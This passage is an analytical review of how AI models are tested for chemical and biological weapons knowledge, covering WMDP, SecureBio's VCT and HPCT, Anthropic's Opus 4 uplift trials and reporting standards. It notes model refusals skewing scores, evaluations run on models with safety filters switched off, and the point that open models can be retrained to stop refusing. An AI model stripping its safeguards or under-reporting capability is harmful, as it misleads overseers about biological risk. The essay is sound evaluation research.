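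They found that a person who always picked the longest option would get 46% of the biology questions right. They then gave three language models the four options without the question. The models scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. All three picked the right answer to the same 405 questions, nearly a third of the total. With random guessing, this would have happened on only about 20 questions.

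Memorisation is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the best of the three, Llama 3.3 70B, has a reported knowledge cutoff of December 2023, three months before WMDP came out. The models could probably guess many answers from the wording of the options. People who write multiple-choice questions tend to make the right answer longer and more carefully qualified than the wrong ones.

O'Brien and colleagues set aside the 405 questions and called the other 868 the robust subset. The scores of an unfiltered model and one of the filtered models show how much difference this makes:

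| Biology questions | Unfiltered model | Filtered model | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8% | 41.2% | 25% |
| The 405 guessable questions | 73.3% | 56.8% | 25% |
| The 868 robust questions | 43.2% | 33.9% | 25% |

The filtered model's score of 41.2% on the full test is well above the 25% expected by chance, but much of that lead comes from the guessable questions. O'Brien and colleagues also used a version of the test in which the model never sees the options side by side. They measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately and took the most probable as its choice. On the 1,076 questions that suited this format, the filtered models did no better than chance. A model that is good at spotting cues may therefore score around 40% on the original test with almost no knowledge of the subject.

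The guessable questions still measure some knowledge. The unfiltered model beat the filtered one by 16.5 points on those questions, but by only 9.3 points on the robust ones. Some answer options are probably true or false on their own, so a model that knows some biology can rule out the false ones without seeing the question. Removing all 405 guessable questions gets rid of a lot of guessing but also some real measurement of knowledge.

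One failed experiment provides further evidence that WMDP scores can rise without a gain in knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had an AI model rewrite the biology papers to be full of errors, then trained their filtered models on the result, hoping that false beliefs would make it harder for the models to learn the truth later. Instead, WMDP scores often went up. The researchers suspect that the text, although wrong, taught the models enough of the language of biology to exploit the cues in the questions.

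These findings also cast doubt on the lowest scores. After unlearning, Zephyr-7B scored 31.2% on the public biology questions, about 15 points below what always choosing the longest answer would have scored. That strategy requires no knowledge of biology, so RMU seems to have damaged the model's ability to process this kind of text, in addition to any facts it removed. Li and colleagues suspected that their method "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". The two sets of questions in the validation probably also shared wording that hinted at the answers, which would be another reason for their scores to match.

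*Deep Ignorance* has the same kind of weakness as the original validation. O'Brien and colleagues took their filter terms from the papers behind the WMDP questions, then used WMDP to measure how much the models still knew. Their results show convincingly that filtering can keep a chosen body of knowledge out of a model, but not that the filter also removed hazardous knowledge that WMDP does not cover.

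### Scores near the top

WMDP's biology section was already easy for the best model of its time. GPT-4 scored 82.2% on it in the original paper, compared with 64.7% in chemistry and 55.3% in cybersecurity. In May 2026, Meta's team tested one of the company's own programming models and three other open models:

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry | WMDP cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 76.5% | 70.5% |
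| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% | 73.3% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% | 65.9% | 69.0% |
| Code World Model | 78.1% | 64.6% | 63.6% |

Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b are effectively tied on WMDP's biology questions, with margins of error of almost two points each, but they are much further apart on tests of practical skill. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, gpt-oss-120b scored 40.7% and Llama 4 Maverick 27.3%. On BioLP-Bench, where a model must find the mistake that would make a laboratory procedure fail, gpt-oss-120b scored 25.0% and Llama 4 Maverick 15.9%. Anyone comparing the two models by their WMDP biology scores would have missed a difference that matters for biological risk.

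This saturation undermines one of the uses Li and colleagues had in mind, in which a score above some threshold would trigger a fuller evaluation, such as testing by biosecurity experts. Capable new models would now all exceed any threshold that GPT-4 met in 2024, so the score would no longer help decide which of them need closer study. Using only the robust subset would remove easy marks but wouldn't add harder questions. Some observers doubt that harder questions of this type would help much. Epoch AI, for instance, has judged that WMDP resembles a science quiz.

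Scores on the chemistry and cybersecurity sections can still rise. But chemistry has fewer questions, so its margins of error are wider, at more than four points for each of Meta's four scores.

### How companies use it in 2026

Developers still report WMDP scores, but usually alongside other tests. Meta used WMDP as one of its public evaluations and added private tests of dual-use knowledge and of work directly applicable to harmful agents. Its programming model did no better than the other open models across these tests, so Meta concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add to existing risk.

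In November 2026, Reflection AI, a developer of open models, gave WMDP a more important role by using the benchmark's full chemistry section to assess whether its Beam model could contribute to chemical weapons. *Beam Model Technical Report* lists scores for open models from 58.6% to 78.2%, with Beam at 62.4%. Reflection AI rated Beam's chemical risk as "Limited", meaning no material increase over comparable open models, based on these scores, an outside evaluation and the practical obstacles any attacker would face. For biological weapons, the company relied instead on newer knowledge tests, tasks for AI agents, a test of refusal and a small trial with human participants.

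Reflection AI was right to stop using the biology section, but the chemistry section, which it kept, has weaker support. Li and colleagues checked the biology questions against a private set, though imperfectly, and O'Brien and colleagues later identified many of the guessable ones. The chemistry section has had neither check in this published work. Reflection AI does acknowledge some limits: a high score does not show that a model can make chemical weapons, and the test does not measure whether a model would help someone.

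Reflection AI's testing procedure may also have hidden part of what Beam can do. The company had each model choose a letter immediately, by comparing probabilities as Li and colleagues had done. This made sense in 2024, when most models answered at once, but Beam is a reasoning model, which normally works through a problem before answering. In the biology tests, Reflection AI let every model reason at its highest setting. On the chemistry questions, Beam did no better than GPT-4 had done more than two years earlier under a similar procedure. Beam may know no more of this chemistry than GPT-4 did, but a company that takes reassurance from a low score needs to rule out the possibility that the procedure lowered it.

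Comparing a model only with its rivals avoids having to decide what score would be dangerous, but it also allows the standard to drift. If each new open model is acceptable because it scores no higher than the ones already available, one release that scores higher raises the limit for all later models.

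## The Virology Capabilities Test: practical skill, with limited circulation

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures the practical skill needed to troubleshoot virology experiments, which factual knowledge alone doesn't provide. Each of its 322 questions describes a laboratory problem, usually with an image, and the test-taker must find the cause or choose the next step. SecureBio published the first results in April 2025 with the Center for AI Safety, which had barred virology questions from Humanity's Last Exam seven months earlier.

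Anyone can download the WMDP benchmark, but SecureBio gives the VCT only to organisations it has approved.

### How SecureBio made the questions

The team wanted to test tacit knowledge, so it recruited people with laboratory experience. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that they had at least a year of graduate-level virology research, and nearly six years on average. Many signed up after talking to the team at the annual meeting of the American Society of Virology, because the project was hard to explain in an unsolicited email.

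Sixty-eight experts submitted more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, and neither side knew who the other was. SecureBio also had non-experts try the questions with web search, and dropped any they could answer. That left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only.

The search check keeps the test from measuring only how well a model looks things up. It also makes the answer key more hazardous, because the key contains only answers that an outsider could not easily find.

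### What the test leaves out

The VCT focuses on laboratory methods with dual-use potential and closely related methods. SecureBio left out general molecular and cell biology, and a small part of virology that it judged too hazardous. The questions are therefore still partly proxies, even though few people can see them. This caution makes sense because several companies hold copies of the test, and any copy could leak.

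SecureBio says that the VCT "does not measure hazardousness per se". Laboratories use all the methods in it every day for beneficial research. The test is still relevant to risk because a model that can troubleshoot a harmless experiment can probably troubleshoot a dangerous one too.

AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), written from the Center for AI Safety's side of the project, treats the score as a reasonable proxy for useful virological ability, which people could apply just as well to harmful ends as to good ones. It argues that public models with this ability raise biological risk by orders of magnitude because hundreds of millions of people can use them. The VCT supports the claim about ability much better than the claim about risk, which assumes that a person with a good adviser can do what a trained virologist can. No one does laboratory work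 in the test. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, SecureBio's account of its year, still called the link between benchmark scores and real-world risk an open question.

### Experts and models in 2025

For a human comparison, SecureBio gave virologists questions in areas they said they specialized in, excluding any they had written or reviewed. The virologists could use the internet, and they averaged 22.1%.

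OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%. SecureBio also compared each model with each expert on the questions that expert had answered, and o3 beat 94% of the experts while Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 81%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median expert, so the public had been using models with this level of skill for over a year before anyone reported it.

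A score of 22.1% seems very low for specialists, but the marking is strict. In the format SecureBio recommends, each question has four to ten statements, and the test-taker has to select all the true ones and none of the false ones. If someone judges each statement correctly with probability *q*, and a question has *k* statements, the chance of getting the whole question right is roughly:

*q*^*k*

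Someone who judges 78% of statements correctly would get all six statements right on only 22% of the questions. Someone who judges 87% correctly would do so on 44%. By this rough estimate, which assumes the statements are independent, o3 scored twice as high as the experts because it misjudged 13% of statements while they misjudged 22%.

The answer key also reflects what a few virologists agreed on, and a virologist working alone may not share their view. SecureBio suspects that models do well because they have learned from the writings of many specialists. A researcher with a problem in a real laboratory would ask several colleagues, so Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, has funded a comparison between models and groups of experts working together. A group is the fairer comparison for a well-staffed laboratory, but an attacker working alone has no colleagues to ask and might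 gain more from a model's help.

The test also simplifies how people use models. Cai, in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, points out that it covers only a single question and reply, whereas a real user could ask follow-up questions or send new results. A beginner might not know enough to describe the problem. SecureBio answers that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point of needing expert advice. That is plausible, but the VCT doesn't test it.

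Some of the virologists who took part said afterwards that a model this good would make them much more productive. When SecureBio asked whether they used language models in their work, all of them said no.

### Scores in 2026

Scores have continued to rise:

| Model | Released or tested | Score on the original VCT |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 33.6% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% |
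| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | about 61% |

When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 before release, the model did better than every expert who had taken the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro had already done so. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* records a further small gain, and its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) puts that model at the top of the chart alongside Claude Opus 5.5.

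The 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from an early version with its biological safety filters switched off, and it leaves out any questions the model refused. The score measures what the model knows. The public version has safeguards and may give less help.

Comparisons with human experts can remind readers what the scores mean, though they are of little use for ranking models that all beat every expert. AI Frontiers warned in 2025 that companies were starting to set their thresholds for concern so high that a real virologist, who has enough skill to do serious harm, would fall below them.

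### Who may see the questions

SecureBio's website *Virology Capabilities Test* offers the dataset free on request to organisations with a track record in biosecurity or AI safety, subject to export restrictions. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes the VCT as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum". The Forum also supported the test's development. According to Mueller and Donoughe, SecureBio licenses its evaluations to several leading developers and has contracts for biological work with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the EU's AI Office.

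SecureBio applies the same principles to all its tests. Developers may not train models on any part of them. SecureBio keeps a separate set of questions that no outside organisation sees, and regularly checks whether models do better on the shared questions than on the private ones. A large gap would suggest that a model had been trained on the shared questions. SecureBio also puts distinctive text, known as canary strings, into its tests and looks for tasks that have leaked.

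SecureBio applies tighter rules to the tests it keeps and runs on a developer's behalf. It does not give the developer the answers or other scoring information, and it reports only overall results so that the developer cannot pick out particular tasks and train for them.

These measures protect the validity of the score more than they protect the public. SecureBio can use the hidden questions to detect whether a model has trained on leaked ones, but by then an attacker may also have the leaked questions. The main protections against misuse are vetting and the decision to leave out the most hazardous virology.

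The public can see the VCT's general method, an example question and the scores. SecureBio publishes the results on a dashboard that covers models from nine companies over more than three years. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* found that question-and-answer benchmarks were the only biological evaluations in company reports with clearly interpretable results, because they usually come with examples. The VCT was one of the three benchmarks of this kind that companies used most.

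### The 2026 revision

SecureBio released a revised test, VCT-v2, in July 2026. It has 279 questions, of which 107 are text-only and 172 need an image. The original had 101 text-only questions, so SecureBio must have added or rewritten some questions as well as deleting others.

SecureBio describes the new version as "more shortcut-resistant", which implies that the original VCT had some shortcuts. A shortcut is a way of reaching the right answer without the skill that the question is meant to test, such as choosing the longest option in WMDP.

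GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions. This is mildly reassuring, because its score should have dropped on the revision if it had used shortcuts to get many of the original questions right. The result isn't conclusive, since SecureBio may also have removed faulty questions, which would raise scores. A weaker model might also have relied on shortcuts more than GPT-6.2 Astra did.

### The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test

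SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) has the same form as the VCT and covers similar laboratory skills, but all 100 questions concern human pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential for misuse. These pathogens include influenza viruses, coronaviruses and poxviruses. The HPCT is therefore closer than the VCT to measuring the weapons-related skills that governments worry about, and a leak would be more serious. Mueller and Donoughe list the HPCT among SecureBio's non-public benchmarks.

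GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% on the HPCT, compared with 52.0% on the VCT. Most of the difference probably comes from easier questions, because human experts also do better on the HPCT. A score of 31% beats the median expert on that test, while the average expert score on the VCT is about 22%. GPT-5.5 was ahead of these scores by roughly 34 points on the HPCT and 30 on the VCT, so its higher HPCT score doesn't necessarily mean it knows more about dangerous pathogens than about virology in general.

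Refusals are a bigger problem on the HPCT than on the VCT. SecureBio reports that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4 did better than GPT-5.5 on the questions they answered, but GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the test and Claude Opus 4 more than 90%. The test has 100 questions, so Claude Opus 4 answered fewer than ten, far too few for a reliable score. The answered questions may also be unrepresentative, since models are most likely to refuse the ones that look most dangerous.

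Suppose a model answers 65 of 100 questions, refuses the rest, and gets 45 right. Its score is 69% if the testers ignore refusals and 45% if they count refusals as wrong. The higher figure is closer to what the model knows and the lower one to what an ordinary user would get from it, so reporting only one can mislead readers.

### How Reflection AI used both tests

Reflection AI's assessment of Beam shows what a developer can learn from the two tests. For *Beam Model Technical Report*, the company ran each test three times on Beam and twelve other open models. It also ran two more SecureBio tests, one on routine molecular biology and one, World-Class Biology, on rare expert knowledge:

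| Test | Questions used | Beam's score | Beam's rank among 13 | Human reference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 200 | 48.5% | 8th | 33% |
| VCT-v2, text only | 107 | 52% | joint 3rd | 21.1% |
| HPCT | 100 | 61% | 1st | 31% |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 37.9% | 8th | 14% |

Beam ranked higher on the tests about viruses than on those about biology in general. This pattern is uncomfortable because anyone can download the model's weights. But Beam led the HPCT by only about one answer in 300 over GLM-5.2, which came second with 60.7%. By the formula used earlier for the WMDP scores, the margin of error for 61% on 100 questions is nearly ten points. Repeating the test three times evens out the randomness in a model's answers but doesn't make up for the small number of questions. It is safer to say that Beam was among the best open models on the HPCT than that it was the best.

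Reflection AI left out all the VCT-v2 questions with images, which make up 62% of the test. Beam scored 52% on the remaining text questions, and Reflection AI warns readers not to treat this as a score on the full version. Beam's overall score would also have been 52% if it had done as well on the image questions, but about 20%, slightly below the human average, if it had got them all wrong.

The omission also removes much of what made the VCT different from older tests. Virologists often diagnose a problem by looking at cells or assay results. A user could describe an image to a text-only model, but a novice might not know which details mattered. The text-only questions do not seem to be easier for people, since experts scored 21.1% on them and about the same on the full original test. Beam's score is therefore still good evidence of how well it can help with problems that a user can put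 into words.

Reflection AI counted refusals on the VCT and HPCT as wrong answers and did not report them separately. SecureBio leaves refusals out of its main scores, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Beam refuses more readily than most open models, so its scores may understate its capabilities. This matters because users can train an open model further to stop it from refusing.

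Reflection AI also says that neither test shows whether Beam would help someone with harmful intentions, whether its advice would work in a laboratory, or how much better a person would do with it. To explore the last question, the company ran a small trial with 20 people who had no scientific background. They had five hours to write a plan for recreating a historical pandemic virus, as a paper exercise. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open model.

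An expert marked the plans against 14 criteria. The designers left out several key criteria so that the marking scheme would not itself be an information hazard. The scheme therefore has the same kind of gap as the VCT, and a high mark would not mean a plan was complete.

Seventeen of the 20 participants scored zero. The average was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The low scores suggest that most novices would make no progress in an afternoon with either model. But the trial had no group working without a model, so it could not measure uplift, and ten people per group is too few when one person can change the result so much. The trial also provides little evidence about people with some laboratory training, who could make the most of the advice that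 the VCT and HPCT measure.

Beam came eleventh of the 13 models on two computer-based tasks for AI agents. Based on all this evidence, Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited" relative to other open models, the same rating it gave for chemistry. The HPCT results are consistent with this rating, since Beam's closest rivals scored almost as high.

### Who checks the answer key?

Because WMDP's questions can be downloaded, O'Brien and colleagues were able to show that models were guessing nearly a third of its biology answers. A critic who suspects a similar fault in the VCT has to get a copy from SecureBio or trust SecureBio's account of the test. Yet the test influences people who will never see it. In written testimony to the US House of Representatives in December 2025, Pannu (2025) cited it as evidence that some language models now outperform expert virologists.

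An independent check of the answer key would be useful. SecureBio noticed a few cases in which AI models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers. The models may have shared a mistake, or the key may have been wrong. The experts themselves also scored low on the test. Strict marking accounts for some of their errors, but some questions may have more than one defensible answer. Donoughe, SecureBio's departing director of AI, writes in the farewell essay *When AI outgrows our best scientists* that scientists tend to overestimate how much they agree with one another, even on topics that seem uncontroversial.

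If 10% of the answers in the key were wrong, a model with perfect knowledge would score only about 90%, because its correct answers to those questions would be marked wrong. Such errors make strong models look weaker than they are, so they don't undermine a warning based on high scores, but they could distort the comparison with human experts. Suppose the key marks as correct a piece of advice that is common in published papers but that many working virologists have found unreliable. A model that had learned it from the papers would outscore those virologists without being any more useful in a laboratory.

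The companies and government bodies that have copies of the test can check it for mistakes, and a developer has an incentive to do so if a high score might delay a release. But they do not have to publish what they find, and some of them are SecureBio's customers. SecureBio says it discloses its funding and never accepts money that depends on a result. This policy addresses the conflict of interest, but the test could still contain honest mistakes.

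SecureBio could have the answer key checked without making it public. It could give a sample of the questions to virologists who had no part in the project and publish the percentage of answers they dispute, as Humanity's Last Exam did. That percentage would not help an attacker. Donoughe points out that experts cannot supply the right answers once models know more than they do, so the check would become less useful as models improve. SecureBio is therefore also working on tests in which models predict the outcomes of new experiments, and the results show whether the predictions were correct.

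## Private tests in AI companies' own reports

SecureBio gives the same virology questions to several AI companies. The companies also commission tests that they don't share with one another, including some about biological weapons. Most people learn of these tests only from the report, usually called a system card or model card, that a company publishes with a new model. The report contains a score, a short description of the test and the company's conclusion.

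Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) reports test results that affected a release. Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Opus 4 after deciding it could not rule out that the model had a dangerous level of ability in biology. It released Sonnet 4, a less capable model, without those safeguards.

### What Anthropic wanted to rule out

Anthropic assigns safeguards by AI Safety Level (ASL). A model needs ASL-3 safeguards if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use CBRN weapons. ASL-4 is for models that could substantially help state programmes. For ASL-3, Anthropic compares the model with the tools people had in 2023. This baseline stays fixed, unlike one based on rival models.

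Most of the tests could rule danger out but not establish it. If a model does badly on one, Anthropic concludes that the model lacks the ability being tested, much as Li and colleagues do with a low WMDP score. Tests that could establish danger are harder to run because they usually require human participants.

Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American government institutes. It ran many biology tests, but withheld some thresholds and results as too sensitive to publish. It gave the complete assessment to the outside organisations that tested the model before release.

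Avoiding hazardous subjects can make a test's results harder to interpret, as one of the biology tests shows. SecureBio's "creative biology" questions are about engineering harmless biological agents, so Anthropic could look for unusual ingenuity without creating an information hazard. Opus 4 averaged 45%, while SecureBio's researchers expected human experts to get about 10%. But Anthropic could not decide what score would be worrying, and treated the result as weak evidence.

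### Seventeen questions out of 33

For another test, biosecurity staff at the consulting firm Deloitte wrote 33 questions directly about biological weapons. Novices with science degrees, people with degrees in the field and experts with doctorates in it answered the questions in the summer of 2024. Outside experts graded the models' answers by hand, using a separate marking guide for each question. Opus 4 beat the human experts on 17 questions. Anthropic would have been concerned if a model had matched or beaten them on 27.

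The 95% margin of error for 17 out of 33 is about 17 percentage points, using the same formula as for the WMDP scores earlier. That gives a range of about 35% to 69%, or roughly 11 to 23 questions. Even the top of that range is below the threshold of 27, so bad luck with the choice of questions probably doesn't explain why Opus 4 fell short.

However, this calculation treats the 33 questions as a random sample of everything an attacker might need to know. If Deloitte wrote several questions about each of a few topics, a model that knows one answer probably knows the related ones, and the true margin of error is wider. If Deloitte instead wrote one question for each essential step, the questions are a complete set rather than a sample, and it matters which 16 the model did not beat the experts on. A model that fails at one unavoidable step may be little use to an attacker, even if it beats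 the experts on all the others.

A reader can't tell which of these descriptions is right. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* uses this test as a case study and lists other details missing from the description, such as whether the questions call for facts or plans, and whether a good answer is a broad summary or a detailed technical one.

The threshold is also harder to reach than it looks, because a model would have to be clearly better than the experts to win 27 questions. If ties are rare, a model exactly as good as the experts should beat them on about half of the questions, as Opus 4 did. Yet ASL-3 is about helping novices, and a novice who could draw on an expert's knowledge would already gain a great deal. This looks like the kind of threshold AI Frontiers had warned about, which a real expert would fail to reach.

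Anthropic considered the scores unreliable because of the hand grading. Two earlier models had beaten the experts on 18 questions, and Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each did so on 17. Anthropic assigned Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 to different safety levels, so it must have based that decision on other evidence.

### The uplift trial

Some of that evidence came from a trial in which groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric, which Anthropic did not publish.

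| Group | Average score | Uplift over internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 times |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 times |

Anthropic had decided that uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that five times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 times was below the lower threshold, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards.

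That was a sensible way to read a small trial, because the plausible range for the uplift includes 2.8 under either reading of the ± figures. The true uplift could be from about 1.4 to 4.4 times if they are 95% margins, or roughly 1.8 to 3.6 times if they are standard deviations among about nine people.

The practical meaning of the scores is much less clear. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, so even a plan that scored 63% would presumably not have worked. Without the rubric, a reader can't tell whether Claude helped with the steps that usually stop attackers or only with easier ones.

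The upper threshold is puzzling too. In a review for Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) point out that five times the control group's 25% is 125%. If the maximum score was 100%, the trial could not have shown more than fourfold uplift. Anthropic's alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, would have required a score of 105% if it means a gain of 80 percentage points. Either the scale went above 100% or this trial could never have reached the level Anthropic considered most serious. Anthropic did not publish the maximum score, which would have settled the question.

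### Why Opus 4 got stricter safeguards

Two other tests gave cause for concern. In one, models completed two long virology tasks on a computer. Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out ASL-3 ability and a score above 80% as evidence for it. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other, with five attempts at each. In the other test, Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the models over three days and noted substantially increased risk from Opus 4 in parts of acquiring a weapon. They also found critical errors that would have caused many attackers to fail.

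Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, explained the decision in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. The company was not certain the model posed a severe bioweapons risk, but had not ruled it out. The extra measures included stronger cybersecurity, defences against users who try to get round the model's refusals, and separate systems to detect harmful use.

Secrecy matters less when a company responds to doubtful results with caution. If the hidden tests exaggerated the danger, the main harm was inconvenience to Anthropic and its customers. The decision on Sonnet 4 requires more trust because Anthropic used the same tests to justify weaker safeguards. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the virology tasks, too high to rule out concern. The participants in its uplift trial used an earlier version of the model, which Anthropic thought was probably less capable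 than the final one. Anthropic planned more analysis but did not expect it to change the decision.

Critics can see these weaknesses only because Anthropic published its thresholds and admitted to testing an earlier version, so they would find fewer in a report from a company that disclosed less.

### Epoch AI's review of eight companies

Ho and Berg examined what eight AI companies had published about their biological testing by June 2025. xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published nothing on whether they did such testing. Benchmarks with automatically marked questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

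The percentages show how much of the evidence an outsider could interpret, but a high percentage doesn't mean that a company was more open. Anthropic described ten evaluations for Opus 4, more than any other company, and several were trials or long tasks that don't count as benchmarks. OpenAI described four for its o3 and o4-mini models, and Google's evaluations were less comprehensive still. Results on public benchmarks were the easiest to interpret, but they were becoming the least informative because models were already scoring near the top of most of them.

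Ho and Berg found the remaining evaluations described in so little detail that readers could do little more than take the companies' word. They accept that avoiding information hazards is a valid reason to keep some details private, such as Anthropic's rubric. But they doubt it is the only reason, because the companies also left out details that seem harmless, including the range of possible scores, who probed the model for dangerous answers, and how they got the best performance out of it.

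This argument is convincing for the range of scores, which would not help an attacker. It is weaker for elicitation, the methods used to get the best performance from a model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* suggests that companies may withhold these methods because they could help attackers or because they are commercially valuable.

Ho and Berg also write that companies have an incentive to test or report too little, since finding a dangerous capability may mean delaying a release or paying for more safeguards. They do not show that any company acted on this incentive. Haste could produce the same gaps, since several teams often run these tests under pressure from a commercial release date.

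Private tests also prevent comparison between companies. Ho and Berg considered o4-mini about as capable as Opus 4 in general, but nobody outside Anthropic could say how o4-mini would have done in the company's uplift trial. Few companies had a comparable trial of their own. Future of Life Institute's table *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one for Anthropic and none for the other six companies it covers (DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI), though Meta had run one for its older Llama 3 model.

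Overall, Ho and Berg did not find strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic's precautions were largely justified, because the tests did not rule out the risk.

### A standard for reporting

Two months later, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. The team included staff from SecureBio and METR, another organisation that evaluates models, and consulted 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society.

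STREAM has 28 criteria. They cover the threat a test relates to, how its authors built and graded it, which version of the model the company tested and how, the results, the human comparison, and the conclusions the company drew. A model report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies.

Many of the criteria cover information that no attacker could use. One covers how closely human graders agreed with one another. Anthropic blamed hand grading for the unreliability of its 33-question test, so this figure would have helped readers decide how much weight to give the score. Others cover whether the company set its thresholds before it saw the results, how long it had to interpret them before release, and what evidence would have changed its mind.

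To meet the criterion that comes closest to the hazardous material, a company must provide at least one example question with an answer. It may black out most of the example if readers can still see how complex the task is. In a made-up example, McCaslin and colleagues remove the agent and the technical steps but keep the form of the request and the approximate length of each deleted passage. They include a note that the question is of about average difficulty for the test. For full marks, the company must state whether its example is typical, since it could otherwise choose an unusually easy or harmless one.

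If a detail is too sensitive even for this treatment, the company can share it with an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publish a statement from that body. The company then loses no marks for leaving the detail out. Readers still have to trust the independent body, but it doesn't profit from the release. Anthropic gave its full assessment to outside partners in 2025. Under STREAM, it would also have needed a public statement from one of them about what they saw.

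STREAM measures only the quality of the reporting, so a company could earn every point by fully describing a worthless test. McCaslin and colleagues therefore warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe.

### How three reports measured up

In October 2025, three members of the STREAM team published *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, which applied the standard to the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these cards for being among the most detailed available. All three came out before the standard, so the companies had no chance to follow it.

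Counting criteria met only in part, 16 of the 23 in the comparison were met by at least one company for at least one test. No company met the other seven. None gave an example question or full details of elicitation, and none specified what results would have overturned its conclusions. On the same count, Google met at most five criteria for any single test, and Anthropic and OpenAI each met at most 11.

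The omissions could change how a reader understood a score. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not whether it had reached a worrying level. When the reviewers added published human scores, the model was ahead of experts on three of six tests and roughly level on the other three. (On one of the six, the virology test, the experts had taken a harder version.)

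OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, using an easier format with a single right answer. In the stricter format that SecureBio recommends, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that the reported scores didn't show. OpenAI disclosed the format it used, but a reader would have needed to know the test well to see why it mattered. SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI's report came out.

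The reviewers made these judgements against their own standard. Two analysts usually assessed each test independently, and the companies' safety teams could object before publication. The reviewers had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

### Meta's three tiers

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (May 2026) sorts chemical and biological tests into tiers by how close they are to harm and who can see them. The first tier is public benchmarks, including WMDP. The second is private tests of dual-use skills, such as the Virology Capabilities Test. The third, "Private High Risk Capabilities", covers work that leads directly to harmful biological agents or to deliberate stand-ins for them. It contains SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and two tests that Meta developed with the company Frontier Design Group and outside experts.

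Even these last two tests use stand-ins for the real agents. For the BioKnowledge Proxy, specialists listed laboratory work that would matter at different phases of an attack, then matched it to agents with similar properties but less potential for harm. They wrote 300 questions about practical know-how and failed experiments. For the BioProtocol Proxy, they wrote 60 full laboratory procedures for 15 low-risk organisms and 400 questions based on those procedures. A leak would therefore do less damage than if the questions were about the real agents, although the choice of stand-ins would still reveal some information.

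Meta compared its programming model, Code World Model, with three other open models:

| Model | BioKnowledge, one right answer (200 questions) | BioKnowledge, several right answers (100 questions) | BioProtocol (400 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.5% ± 5.3 | 42.2% ± 8.8 | 50.3% ± 4.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 71.8% ± 6.0 | 40.7% ± 8.8 | 46.0% ± 4.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 71.1% ± 6.2 | 35.2% ± 8.8 | 51.0% ± 4.7 |
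| Code World Model | 69.5% ± 5.5 | 28.7% ± 7.5 | 43.6% ± 4.7 |

The first two columns show how private scores can mislead. The two sets of questions have the same origin and purpose, but every model scored at least 30 points lower when it had to find all the right answers. Readers would get a very different impression of the same model if a company reported only "about 70%" than if it reported only "about 30%".

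Meta also has smaller margins of error than Anthropic because it used more questions than Anthropic's 33. The margins still overlap in most comparisons, but Code World Model came last in all three columns, which supports Meta's claim that it was no more capable than models already available.

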